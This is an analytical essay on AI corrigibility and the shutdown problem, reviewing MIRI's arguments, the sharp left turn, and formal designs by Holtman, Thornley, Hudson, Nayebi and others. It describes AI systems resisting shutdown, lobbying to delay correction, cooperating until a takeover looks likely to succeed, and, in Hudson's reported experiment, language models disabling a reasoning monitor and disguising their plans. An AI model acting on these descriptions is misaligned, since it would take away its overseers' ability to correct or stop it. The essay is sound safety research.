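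The evidence is limited. MIRI itself says far less work has gone into this problem than into string theory, and the 2015 paper covers only agents that maximise expected utility. One commenter wrote that a strong case would need about twenty such papers, each relaxing the assumptions and showing which ways around the problem remained. Thornley's later theorems about agents in general are a step in that direction.

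Yudkowsky goes further and calls corrigibility "anti-natural" to consequentialist reasoning, which chooses actions by their expected results. In MIRI's list, he compares training for corrigibility to teaching a system how addition works and then trying to make it answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. Training might produce that answer in familiar cases, but he expects the exception to fail on problems very different from those the system was trained on.

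The 2025 post gives a more concrete reason. A capable system solves hard problems by finding ways around obstacles that its programmers did not foresee. If a safety rule makes a goal harder to reach, the system can use the same skill to get around the rule. According to the post, trying to build something both very capable and very corrigible will probably undermine its capability or its corrigibility, and perhaps both.

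This plausibly describes a system that has some other goal and obeys safety rules as an exception. But the comparison with arithmetic seems too strong. An answer of 555 is wrong whatever anyone wants, while accepting shutdown is a mistake only for an agent that would achieve its goals better by continuing to run. Yudkowsky also holds that intelligence can in principle serve any compact goal, and it is unclear why deference to a principal could not be such a goal.

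He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. So the anti-naturalness claim is best understood as a prediction about what training will produce without such a textbook, rather than a claim that a solution is impossible. Behaviour that looks corrigible can come from an agent that wants to be correctable or from one that has learned that cooperating during tests benefits it, and both may score equally well.

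Max Harms, who has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only top-level goal, replied in the comments that he did not see why Yudkowsky and Soares were so sure. He agrees the pressure against corrigibility is real, but thinks a nearly corrigible agent might also tend to become more corrigible, and he does not know which tendency is stronger. He considers the attempt so risky that he would much prefer nobody built superintelligence for now.

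### The sharp left turn

Soares gives a separate reason to expect good behaviour in weaker systems to disappear. He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in video games and simulated worlds. The company teaches the AI to answer moral questions well and to let certain characters remove it from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown. The training works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy.

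In the scenario Soares calls the "sharp left turn", an AI system's abilities start to generalise far beyond its training, to fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. The system keeps its improved ability to judge situations accurately, but its training to accept shutdown fails. This does not require the AI to rewrite its own code, since humans gained abilities far beyond those of chimpanzees without being able to redesign their brains.

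The argument depends on a difference in how training affects beliefs and goals. A system with false beliefs makes bad predictions in every field, so many kinds of training push it towards the same sound methods of reasoning. Training does not correct goals in the same way when several goals lead to the same rewarded behaviour. The OpenMind system might have learned to defer to its operators, or it might have learned to leave a game whenever it would lose points by resisting. Its behaviour in the games would be the same either way. If it had learned the second, it might resist once new abilities let it do so without losing points.

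Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave them appetites for food and sex. When people became able to understand genetic fitness, they did not start to care about it directly, and they invented contraception. Carlsmith replies that evolution could not have aimed human motives at genetic fitness, because early humans had no such concept. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human writing early in training, so developers can at least try to build motives around them. Developers can also look ahead and change the training, as Soares acknowledges. Neither point guarantees success, but together they make evolution weak evidence about how often the transfer will fail.

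*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, sets out the opposite view, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. It attributes the disagreement partly to different assumptions about supervision, which seems right. If people keep checking and retraining a system as it enters each new field, its alignment training can keep up with its abilities. A system that teaches itself new sciences without supervision would not get this correction. The review's conclusion is still mostly pessimistic.

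Self-modification would make supervision harder. "Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that an AI able to change itself would fix whatever it considered a flaw. If it considered its acceptance of correction a flaw, it could quickly undo years of careful training. An AI that cared about remaining correctable would presumably protect that trait, so the warning applies mainly to an AI that had learned to accept correction only as a habit.

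Soares expects most of the advance warning to be evidence that people have already seen, so those who doubt him now may go on doubting until it is too late. He admits that this is an awkward feature of his theory. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and he might also reconsider if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. But he did not specify the thresholds, so it is hard to test his prediction against progress since 2022.

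### One critical attempt

Step 3 does not require a sharp left turn. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to testing whether a colleague, Bob, would be a safe dictator by first making him the mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople can still remove him, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Similarly, people can safely test an AI only while it has no realistic chance of taking over.

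Researchers could try to make a weaker system believe that it had such a chance. They would then have to rely on an untested theory of how its behaviour in the simulation relates to its behaviour in the real situation. Yudkowsky adds that they would have to predict which problems will arise in more powerful systems, reproduce them in the laboratory, and find solutions that still work later. He thinks this could help, but doubts that anyone would catch all the dangerous problems.

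Another commenter on the 2025 post replied that basic corrigibility only means that people can change an AI's present goals, and that people can adapt gradually if everything else changes gradually. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, its failures should be only slightly worse than earlier ones, and developers can fix them before the next step. This is the best reply to step 3, because it removes the sudden jump from systems people can test to systems they can't.

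However, behaviour can change suddenly even when ability grows slowly. Suppose an agent values continued cooperation at 5, a successful takeover at 10 and a failed one at 0. It will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeds 50 percent. If that chance starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a month, the agent will cooperate without exception for more than four years before making its first attempt, which will be more likely to succeed than to fail.

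The gradual approach works better if agents differ. An agent that expects only 1 from cooperating will try as soon as its chance is above 10 percent, and will usually fail where people can see it. Agents that misjudge their chances may also try too early. Developers would learn from these failures if they also treated them as warnings about more patient agents. If developers only trained away the visible attempts, they might be left with the agents that wait.

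A third commenter also offered a rough model of how much training corrigibility would need. In this model, the amount doubles each time AI systems can handle tasks twice as long, while total training grows by a factor of 1.5. After ten doublings, corrigibility would take up about 18 times its original share of training. A starting share of 0.1 percent would remain manageable, but one of 3 percent would grow to more than half. The commenter thought the approach would probably work until AI had multiplied the economy tenfold, but was much more worried about the period after that, when people might no longer understand what the models were doing.

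A system with imperfect goals might also have the power to take over and choose not to, because it had other priorities or faced other pressures. Another commenter pointed out that this describes most people and organisations. Step 3 therefore shows that a single failure could be final, but not that the first powerful system will fail.

### Insufficient or useless?

The argument is strongest against a developer who treats good results on present systems as proof that a method will work for superintelligence. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied whether simple reinforcement-learning agents learn to avoid interruption. One standard type, the Q-learner, does not, because it rates each situation by the best action available afterwards and so never learns to expect that someone will stop it from taking that action. According to Arbital, this safety comes from a blind spot that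 a more general intelligence would probably lack. The method's success with Q-learners therefore gives little reason to expect it to work for superintelligence.

Other successes might have better explanations, and even an unexplained one is some evidence. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a training method would keep a superintelligence corrigible. The researcher expects present models trained this way to pass a test 95 percent of the time if the method would work, and still 80 percent of the time if it would not, because they are too weak for the defect to matter. A pass then raises the researcher's estimate from 30 percent to only about 34, while a failure lowers it to about 10. If a better test let bad methods pass only 40 percent of the time, a pass would raise the estimate to about 50.

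The numbers are invented, but they show how near-term research can be useful even if most of MIRI's argument is right. It can expose methods that already fail and develop tests that are harder for a superficially corrigible system to pass. MIRI acknowledges in its list that people can learn a great deal from systems too weak to kill them. Near-term work would be useless for superintelligence only if its results were equally likely whether or not a method would eventually work, and the four steps don't establish that.

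MIRI's researchers also worry that such work could do harm. Soares expects AI systems to score better and better on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, giving people a false sense of security. Yudkowsky adds that a safe but weak system does not stop someone else from building a dangerous one soon afterwards. Whether near-term work helps therefore depends partly on how developers use the time and confidence it gives them. The 2025 post recommends that developers stop pushing AI capability as far as it will go, and treats corrigibility as a project for researchers who may be many decades from being able to aim an AI at a chosen goal.

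## Designs meant to work whatever the architecture

Some researchers try to solve corrigibility without knowing how anyone will build superintelligence. They describe it in terms of an agent's preferences, rewards or beliefs, and prove results about every agent that fits the description. A proof about agents that maximise expected utility covers any system that does so, whether it is a neural network or a hand-written program. This would let the comprehensive approach cover superintelligence without forecasting future technology. But developers would have to make a superintelligent system satisfy each proof's assumptions about the agent.

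### A layer for any utility maximiser

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Koen Holtman explains his safety layer for utility maximisers using an agent that runs a car factory. In each time step the agent can build ten petrol cars, for a reward of 2 each, or ten electric cars, for a reward of 1 each. After six steps the public decides it wants no more petrol cars and presses a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2.

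The agent obeys the button, but it can also build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for a later press. Each round of lobbying loses the agent 2 points, while each extra step of petrol production earns it 10 points more than electric production. In Holtman's simulations, the agent lobbied whenever it had any power to delay the press. If one round delayed the press by a step and a half or more, the button was never pressed during the factory's 25 steps.

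In one set of simulations, Holtman stopped the lobbying by raising the reward for electric cars after the button press to exactly 2. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one. His safety layer therefore makes the agent calculate the balancing amount when someone presses the button, an idea he takes from Armstrong's work on utility indifference. The earlier versions let an agent build machinery that ignored the button. Holtman says his design fixes this by giving the agent an incentive to protect the key parts of its own safety layer. He proves that it meets all five requirements from 2015 and a sixth of his own.

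The proof covers what Holtman calls non-hostile universes, since in a hostile one an outside force might be strong enough to break the layer. He also accepts that, unlike the agent in his proof, an agent that has to learn about its world can make prediction mistakes that weaken the layer.

Yudkowsky, who had seen only the abstract, said he would be very surprised if the paper did what it claimed. Alex Turner, known for theorems about when agents seek power, read about six pages and objected that Holtman had proved a formal property that might correspond to corrigible behaviour in certain situations. He asked how an agent whose only evidence about the button is a signal of 0 or 1 would distinguish people pressing it from a rock falling on it.

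Holtman replied that he had proved the properties he defined, under stated conditions, and that nobody could guarantee zero risk. He said engineers routinely get present systems to recognise a simple signal such as a stop button. He advised that, without massive breakthroughs, nobody should build an AI that rebuilds its entire way of reasoning.

That is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it gives up some of the generality. The layer places a condition on the architecture, because it works only if designers can find something in the agent's model of the world that represents the button, and if that representation keeps its meaning as the agent learns. Holtman also mentions a case from his later work in which an agent provably meets all the requirements but is still less corrigible than people would like.

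### An agent that is unsure what people want

Holtman adds deference to a goal that lacks it, whereas Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) tried to make deference follow from the goal itself. In their off-switch game, a robot's goal is to satisfy its human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

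Say the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its action is worth 10 to the human and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the human knows the true value and stops only a harmful action, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot waits because the human's decision contains information that it lacks. It needs no special rule about the off switch.

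This argument assumes that the robot correctly describes the range of things the human might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which it does not. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader theory in which a machine learns a person's goals by working with that person. In Carey's game, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half. Only the human knows which case applies. There is a 10 percent chance that a sign error by the programmers makes the system value the bad outcome at 54 instead of −50.

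A faulty system takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because it expects to gain at least 2 by doing so. The disaster therefore happens in 5 percent of games, which lowers the human's average result by 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2 in a game, so no strategy gives a positive expected result.

A shutdown command does not help if the system is free to refuse it, because a faulty system will refuse. If Carey instead hard-codes the system to obey, the human can order the safe action and shut the system down if it takes the risky one. The payoff is then 1 when the system works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But if the system can reach its goal in a way that avoids the shutdown button, the human again faces an expected loss.

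The off-switch result holds when the designers have specified the robot's beliefs and possible rewards correctly, but people need a shutdown button most when the designers have made a mistake. Carey recommends looking for systems that stay safe under a weaker assumption, such as the correctness of one small, verified module. Firt's controller is meant to be such a module, but it too fails if a solver can get around it.

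### Thornley's first theorem

Thornley instead looked for conditions that cause the problem, so that designers would know which ones to violate. In the situation he studies, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These actions change only the probability of a press, which might be 50 percent if the agent leaves the button alone, 10 percent if it tries to prevent a press and 90 percent if it tries to cause one.

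The first theorem concerns agents that meet six conditions, which Thorstad sets out as follows:

1. The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what other options are available.
2. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
3. It prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes better.
4. It does not care if probability moves between outcomes to which it is indifferent.
5. It decides what to do now by predicting what it would choose later.
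6. It cares about where its actions lead, and not about whether it tampered with the button on the way.

If such an agent prefers staying on, it will reliably try to prevent the button press. In the example, preventing the press raises the agent's chance of staying on from 50 to 90 percent. If the agent prefers shutting down, it will try to cause the press. The theorem does not require the agent to have a utility function, so it applies more broadly than the 2015 results.

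This argument doesn't apply to an agent with no preference either way, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that such agents are rare, because an agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have a preference. His third theorem adds that a patient agent will give up some of what it values now to influence a press later, and that more patient agents will give up more. To be sure that an agent will leave the button alone, its designers therefore have to make it violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. On a first look, Thornley found no condition that a useful agent could clearly violate and whose violation would clearly help.

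A designer could accept that the agent will have a preference about being shut down and try to choose that preference. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) explores giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down and a useful task as its secondary goal. The AI would work in a weak sandbox (an isolated computing environment) inside a much stronger one, with the shutdown button between the two. An AI too weak to reach the button would do the task, while one capable enough to worry its makers would break out of the weak sandbox and press the button.

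This design works only if every dangerous ability, including the ability to manipulate people, gives the AI a quick way to reach the button. Conitzer also worries that people might respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and restarting the AI, or might come to depend on an AI that one day works out how to shut itself down.

### What a shutdown request tells the agent

Thorstad argues that Thornley's proof, which he does not challenge, leaves out the request to shut down. When Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, he drops it if Thorstad tells him to. The dog would rather eat the thing than not, but once told to drop it, he would rather drop it. The theorem describes only the first kind of preference, which an agent has before anyone asks it to stop.

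A request gives the agent evidence. Suppose it values continued operation at 10, shutdown at 0 and a catastrophe at −1,000, and at first puts the chance that its work will end in catastrophe at 0.1 percent. Continuing is then worth about 9. If an urgent request from its operators raises its estimate to 2 percent, continuing is worth

0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2,

and the agent now prefers shutdown. With these numbers it changes its mind at a probability of about 1 percent. All six of Thornley's conditions can still hold, but the agent no longer wants to prevent the press.

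The agent may also care about the request itself. If it values respecting people's wishes, it may be indifferent to having tampered with the button when nobody had asked it to stop, but object to tampering with it after a request. Such an agent violates the sixth condition.

Thornley considers training agents to dislike resisting shutdown. He expects this to be difficult because what counts as resistance depends on human preferences. For example, an agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by satisfying its user is not. Thorstad replies that such special training is needed only if the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. He argues that this is a much stronger claim than that agents will sometimes do what people do not want, and gives the example of his dog, which is sometimes disobedient but will not eat him.

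Thorstad's objection succeeds against anyone who uses the theorem by itself to predict that useful agents will resist shutdown in a catastrophe. It helps less with designing a safeguard, because a shutdown request persuades only an agent that already regards the catastrophe as bad. Carey's faulty system values the disaster at 54, so a warning that the disaster is likely would not deter it. Neither the theorem nor the dog example settles the empirical question of whether real systems will have errors that large.

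### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley proposes making the agent's preferences incomplete. Under Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between trajectories of equal length but none between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is the agent's whole sequence of situations and actions until it shuts down. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A over B, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

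Lacking a preference in this sense is different from being indifferent. If someone is indifferent between a short life that produces 5 paperclips and a long one that also produces 5, adding a paperclip to the long life makes them prefer it. A POST agent would prefer a long life with 6 paperclips to an equally long one with 5, but it would still have no preference between either of them and the short life. No utility function can represent this pattern, because the short life would need the same utility as two lives with different utilities. POST avoids the difficulty raised by the second theorem because that theorem assumes that slightly improving one option always ends a lack of preference.

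The POST agent usually won't resist shutdown at random, because resisting uses up resources and tends to change the probability of each length without making any length certain. Suppose an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone will make 4 paperclips if its life is short and 10 if it is long. Disabling the button would take resources and reduce these figures to 3 and 9, but it would also cut the chance of a short life from 50 to 10 percent. An ordinary maximiser compares the expected totals, which are 7 paperclips if it leaves the button alone and 8.4 if it disables it, so it disables the button. The POST agent compares the options separately for each length, and leaves the button alone because disabling it would mean fewer paperclips in both a short life and a long one.

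Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, a POST agent acts as though it were certain that it could not affect its chance of shutdown at any moment, even if its only goal is to make paperclips. He describes POST as a third line of defence in case developers fail to make agents that always do what people want or that reliably dislike resisting shutdown. Both aims depend on complicated human preferences, and he expects POST to be easier to train because it is simpler.

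Rubi Hudson argues in *Corrigibility Transformation* that this falls short of corrigibility. An agent that ignores how likely each length is will treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as though survival were guaranteed. If the command has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the agent might sacrifice output to prepare for that case, and some of those preparations could be harmful.

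### Training agents to ignore length

The training method is called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). An agent goes through the same task several times and gets less reward if it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. Because it cannot see or remember which lengths it chose before, it cannot alternate between them, so its best policy is to choose at random.

Thornley and his co-authors first tried this with simple agents in gridworlds, small simulated grids on which an agent moves one square at a time. Their paper, *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, appeared in a journal in 2025. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended the work to deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, and to language models.

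In the gridworlds the agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. The researchers score it on two measures. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

Neutrality = −Σ *p*(*l*) log₂ *p*(*l*),

where *p*(*l*) is the probability that its life has length *l*. With two possible lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split about 0.47. The other measure, Usefulness, compares the coins that the agent collects with the most it could expect to collect in a life of the same length:

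Usefulness = Σ *p*(*l*) × (expected coins at length *l* ÷ maximum expected coins at length *l*).

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that DReST agents were 11 percent more useful than ordinary agents on a test set when trained with the PPO algorithm, and 17 percent more useful when trained with A2C. The language models, which included Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also scored high on neutrality and close to the maximum on usefulness.

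A further test gave the language models an unfamiliar task in which they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DReST reduced the share of answers in which they did so by 5 to 20 percentage points across four models. When the benefit of influencing shutdown was small, the share fell by 17 to 27 points. This is good evidence that the training carries over to somewhat different situations. But the reductions varied a lot between models, and interfering with shutdown less often is still far from the dependable neutrality that a superintelligent agent would need. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are also small models.

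### What ignoring length costs

Thorstad's objection to POST is that the usefulness score conceals a loss of performance. Take a grid in which the agent can collect 1 coin in a short life or 100 in a long one, and can choose the length for certain. An ordinary agent chooses the long life and gets 100 coins. A fully neutral agent chooses each length half the time, so it averages

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.5 coins.

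Its usefulness is nevertheless

0.5 × (1 ÷ 1) + 0.5 × (100 ÷ 100) = 1,

the highest possible score. If the long life offered 1,000 coins, the neutral agent would average 500.5 and still score 1. More possible lengths can make the loss worse. With ten lengths, of which only the longest offers 100 coins and the others 1 each, the average falls to 10.9.

Thorstad compares this with a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail, you will be better off with the money, so you should keep it. The argument ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does the best it can at each length and ignores its ability to change the length.

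As Thorstad notes, Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, which the expected number of coins captures better. The 11 and 17 percent gains are therefore in coins collected within a given length, and the total number collected could still be lower.

The loss is largest when an agent can determine how long it runs, as it can in the grid. When every action leaves both lengths possible, a POST agent collects what it can at each length instead of choosing between them at random, though it won't give up any of that to make the longer run more likely. Developers can also avoid some of the loss by measuring length up to shutdown rather than to the end of a task. Otherwise, an assistant might have no preference between finishing a two-hour job and giving up after a minute.

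Some loss of performance will probably remain, because an agent is valuable partly because it keeps itself working. A company that runs a server wants the software to prevent crashes, but a POST agent may treat some crashes like any other early shutdown. Thornley presents his proposal as a backup for when other kinds of training fail, and in that case losing half the coins may be acceptable. But he also wrote in 2024 that if safe agents are not useful, developers may choose to build agents that are useful but not safe, which would make the loss of performance a safety problem too.

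### Rewarding the agent as though it had refused

Hudson claims to make nearly any goal corrigible without this loss. The transformation has three steps:

1. The agent gets a free option to refuse any update, including shutdown, that arrives through an official channel. It then has no reason to spend resources on preventing updates.
2. Each choice earns an immediate reward equal to the value that the original goal would predict for it if the agent refused updates. The agent gets this amount whether or not it actually refuses.
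3. Accepting updates earns a small bonus.

Take again the agent with a task worth 10, a 50 percent chance of a shutdown request and a cost of 1 for disabling the button. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

| Agent's choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the button alone, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable the button, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
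| Disable the button, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent does best under the original goal by refusing shutdown, but under the transformed goal it does best by leaving the button alone and accepting shutdown, as its designers want. It also optimizes only for immediate reward, so it has no incentive to keep itself running to earn more.

Hudson proves that until somebody requests an update, the transformed agent performs as well as the original. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on its own survival and that the world responds to an action the same way whatever goal the agent has. A further theorem shows that if agents have a rich enough choice of actions, a goal that lets people interrupt an action halfway cannot be consequentialist. The reward must depend on the situation and the action chosen, not on what happens afterwards.

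This gives some support to Yudkowsky's claim that corrigibility is unnatural for consequentialist reasoning. But it also suggests a way to keep most of the benefit of such reasoning, because Hudson's rewards are predictions of consequences.

In a realistic system, those predictions would come from a trained component called a critic, which would estimate what would happen if the agent refused updates. Its estimates would have to be good in unfamiliar situations, and a critic rewarded for accuracy might steer the agent towards whatever is easiest to predict. Hudson suggests removing that incentive by making two critics compete. The system also has to learn to pursue the immediate reward. Hudson thinks short-term goals are a reasonable default for a neural network, but doesn't claim to be certain.

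Another weakness is that the calculation values every action as though no update will stop the agent. On a construction site, it would score machinery that is quick to use but dangerous to abandon above slower machinery that is safe to stop at any time. Hudson answers that the original goal can cover harm caused by shutdown. Designers would then have to anticipate the danger and penalise the machinery directly.

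Hudson adds a penalty for creating successor agents that are not corrigible, and assumes a known list of the actions that create them. In the short term, the list might include every action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal. But a superintelligent agent might find ways to make a successor that are not on the list.

Hudson tested the transformation in two gridworlds. In one, the agent's path to its target crossed two tiles that might trigger a shutdown signal. The agent was supposed to disable the unofficial signal and accept the official one. The transformed agent usually did so, while agents trained in other ways, including with extra rewards for updates and a hard-coded rule to accept them, almost never did. In the other gridworld, where agents picked fruit and sometimes received a new goal, the transformed agent came closest to the intended behaviour, although large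 rewards for updates worked about as well.

In a third experiment, Hudson gave three language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo) programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. He warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When the models' goal was to pass the tests and they had the information needed to disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73.4 percent of cases and tried to disguise their reasoning in 17.3 percent. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, the figures fell to 1.0 and 0.1 percent.

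The models still cheated at a rate of 92.2 percent, and the monitor caught nearly all of it. Hudson intended this, because the transformation is supposed to remove only the resistance to correction and leave the original goal unchanged. However, the models were given the corrigible goal in their prompt. Their behaviour shows that they could understand and act on that goal, but not that training would make a system adopt it, or that a system with some other goal would follow the prompt.

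### Ranked goals

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) argues against putting everything into a single reward. He considers agents that add up their rewards over time, in settings where they can switch themselves off, rewire their reward to a very high constant, or cause catastrophes that are wrongly rewarded. He proves that no single reward meets all five corrigibility requirements from 2015 across these settings. This result does not seem to apply to Hudson's goal, because the agent counts only the immediate reward and receives it before the action takes effect, so rewiring comes too late to increase it.

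Nayebi uses five components instead. In order of priority, the agent should defer to its human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid large or irreversible effects, and do its task. He weights each component heavily enough that success on the ones below it cannot make up for failing at it.

For a task worth between −10 and 10, weights of 43 for deference, 23 for keeping the switch working, 22 for truthfulness, 21 for caution and 1 for the task can satisfy his conditions. An assistant that acts without waiting for the human's permission scores −1 on deference instead of 1, and so loses 86 points. It gains nothing for keeping the switch working, because waiting already earns the full score. It could gain at most 44 points for truthfulness, 21 for caution and 20 for the task. Those add up to 85, which is less than the 86 it would lose, so it waits.

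This design does not require the assistant to be uncertain about what the human wants, so it avoids the problem Carey raised with the off-switch game. However, the ideal assistant in the one-step model always waits for permission, which brings back the delays that make human review of every proposal impractical. The truthfulness component checks only whether each statement is true, so an assistant could get a perfect score for a misleading selection of true statements, or for saying nothing.

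Nayebi shows that when training is imperfect, the chance of a safety failure is at most a constant times the total error. With the weights above, the constant is about 2.3, so if the total error were 0.01, the chance of failure in a single decision would be at most about 2.3 percent. He also extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves. He argues that the remaining problem is the ordinary machine-learning one of covering enough situations and generalising to new ones.

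But that ordinary problem is a large part of what MIRI's researchers worry about. In the one-step result, Nayebi bounds the largest error in the agent's learned utility across all possible histories, so good average accuracy is not enough. If a system finds a kind of action absent from its training data, and its deference component mistakenly approves it, the ranking gives that mistake the highest priority.

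### A limit on checking arbitrary agents

Nayebi proves that no general test can determine whether a finished agent, however built, is corrigible if an adversary may have modified it in arbitrary ways. Whether such an agent will ever violate corrigibility is undecidable, meaning no procedure can give the right answer in every case.

The proof uses the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. The usual way to extend this result is to imagine an agent that runs some arbitrary program in the background, obeys its principal while the program runs, and disobeys if the program stops. A perfect test for future disobedience would also reveal whether the program stops, so no such test can exist.

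Corrigible agents could still exist despite this result, and developers could still prove that a particular agent is safe. The same kind of argument rules out a general test for whether programs will ever crash, but engineers still write reliable software by restricting how they write it. Nayebi also describes a restricted form of verification that is practical, which checks only whether the agent will violate corrigibility within a fixed number of steps.

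The result does count against hoping to inspect whatever architecture comes along. A guarantee for superintelligence would have to come from limits on how people build the system or on how long the guarantee lasts. The designs in this section all impose limits of the first kind, and some of them also depend on the people around the agent:

| Design | What it assumes about the agent | What else it needs |
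|---|---|---|
| Holtman's layer | It maximises expected utility, predicts well and has an identifiable representation of the button | No outside force strong enough to break the layer |
| Off-switch game | It wants what its human wants and has correct beliefs about what that might be | A human whose decisions are informative |
| Thornley's POST | It has no preference between lives of different lengths, however much better one is | Developers willing to accept some loss of performance |
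| Conitzer's safety valve | It wants above all to shut down, quickly and without side effects | A way to the button for every dangerous ability |
| Hudson's transformation | It pursues only its immediate reward, which rests on accurate predictions | Some cost to blocking updates, and a list of actions that create incorrigible agents |
| Nayebi's ranked goals | Its learned safety components stay accurate in every situation it can reach | A human who can judge the actions it proposes |

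## Will superintelligent systems be built like present ones?

General designs assume only a few things about an agent, whereas methods developed on present systems may depend on almost any detail of how those systems work. These systems are mostly large language models, which developers first train to predict text and then adjust by reinforcement learning. If superintelligence comes from another kind of system, a method that makes language models accept shutdown might not work on it.

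### Byrnes's brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, predicts that language models will never become superintelligent, whatever developers add to them. People can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue by themselves, but he expects that language models will still need people to step in, assign tasks and keep such a project on track.

The human brain shows that some algorithm can do better. Byrnes thinks the cortex runs one general learning algorithm, which starts out knowing almost nothing and is repeated across about 100 million similar units. The brain's design is simple enough to fit in the genome. It evolved little after humans and chimpanzees separated, yet people used it to invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody understands how the cortex works, but Byrnes thinks superintelligence will follow soon after someone does.

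He guesses that after a brain-like system first does something impressive, researchers will need 0 to 30 person-years of work, and at most about two calendar years, to turn it into a superintelligence. Training might take only the computing power of one gaming graphics card. If so, researchers would have almost no chance to test corrigibility on weaker versions.

In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, a commenter objects that a new algorithm would first work inefficiently, on a large computing cluster, and that someone would use it to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Byrnes answers objections of this kind by asking what would hold the weaker systems back for so long, and he can't think of anything. The commenter is probably right about the order, since engineers usually get something working before they make it efficient.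 But the warning period could still be much shorter than the time researchers have had to study language models.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes explains why safety methods for language models would fail on a brain-like system. He starts from where a system gets its abilities. A language model learns from text to write what a person would have written, and he illustrates how much this contributes with partly made-up chances of solving a hard mathematical problem:

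| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After learning to predict text | 0.1% |
| After reinforcement learning from human feedback | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 30% |

On these numbers, predicting text supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten. The model also picks up ordinary human habits from this prediction, including helpfulness without a hidden plan, and later training mostly selects among behaviours it already has. A brain-like system would instead build all its behaviour by reinforcement learning. It could learn that people value honesty, just as it learns that water runs downhill, without acquiring any wish to be honest.

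Programmers would have to supply that wish through the reward, and Byrnes says nobody knows how. A reward based on what people observe can't distinguish a system that avoids bad behaviour from one that avoids getting caught. The system would also keep changing its weights (the numbers in a neural network that determine what it does) as it worked, so a test would describe only the system as it was when tested.

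He also doubts that weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. Suppose a system has spent six months building a strategy for a new company. A supervisor that checks one decision in a thousand can't judge that decision without knowing most of what the system has learned, so it would have to redo much of the project.

### LeCun and the companies betting on alternatives

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also thinks that language models are the wrong route. Before leaving the company in 2025, he said that scaling them up would not be enough to reach human-level AI, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026). His alternative learns to predict a compressed description of what it sees instead of every word or pixel. A second system acts, learns from the results and applies the lessons elsewhere. A robot using one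 of Meta's models of this type moved unfamiliar objects on command.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion. David Silver, who led reinforcement-learning research at DeepMind, raised a similar sum in April for a company that plans to reach superintelligence without imitating human data. These investments show that serious researchers are trying to replace language models, but not that they will succeed. The head of one start-up in the field told Transformer that current general-purpose world models, which predict how their surroundings will change, were roughly at the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

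The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone told Transformer that AI based on the brain might be quite dangerous. He thinks people may have "dodged a bullet" by first commercialising models trained on human text, because such models start out fairly close to something helpful and honest. If he and Byrnes are right, a change of architecture would make corrigibility harder to achieve and present methods less useful.

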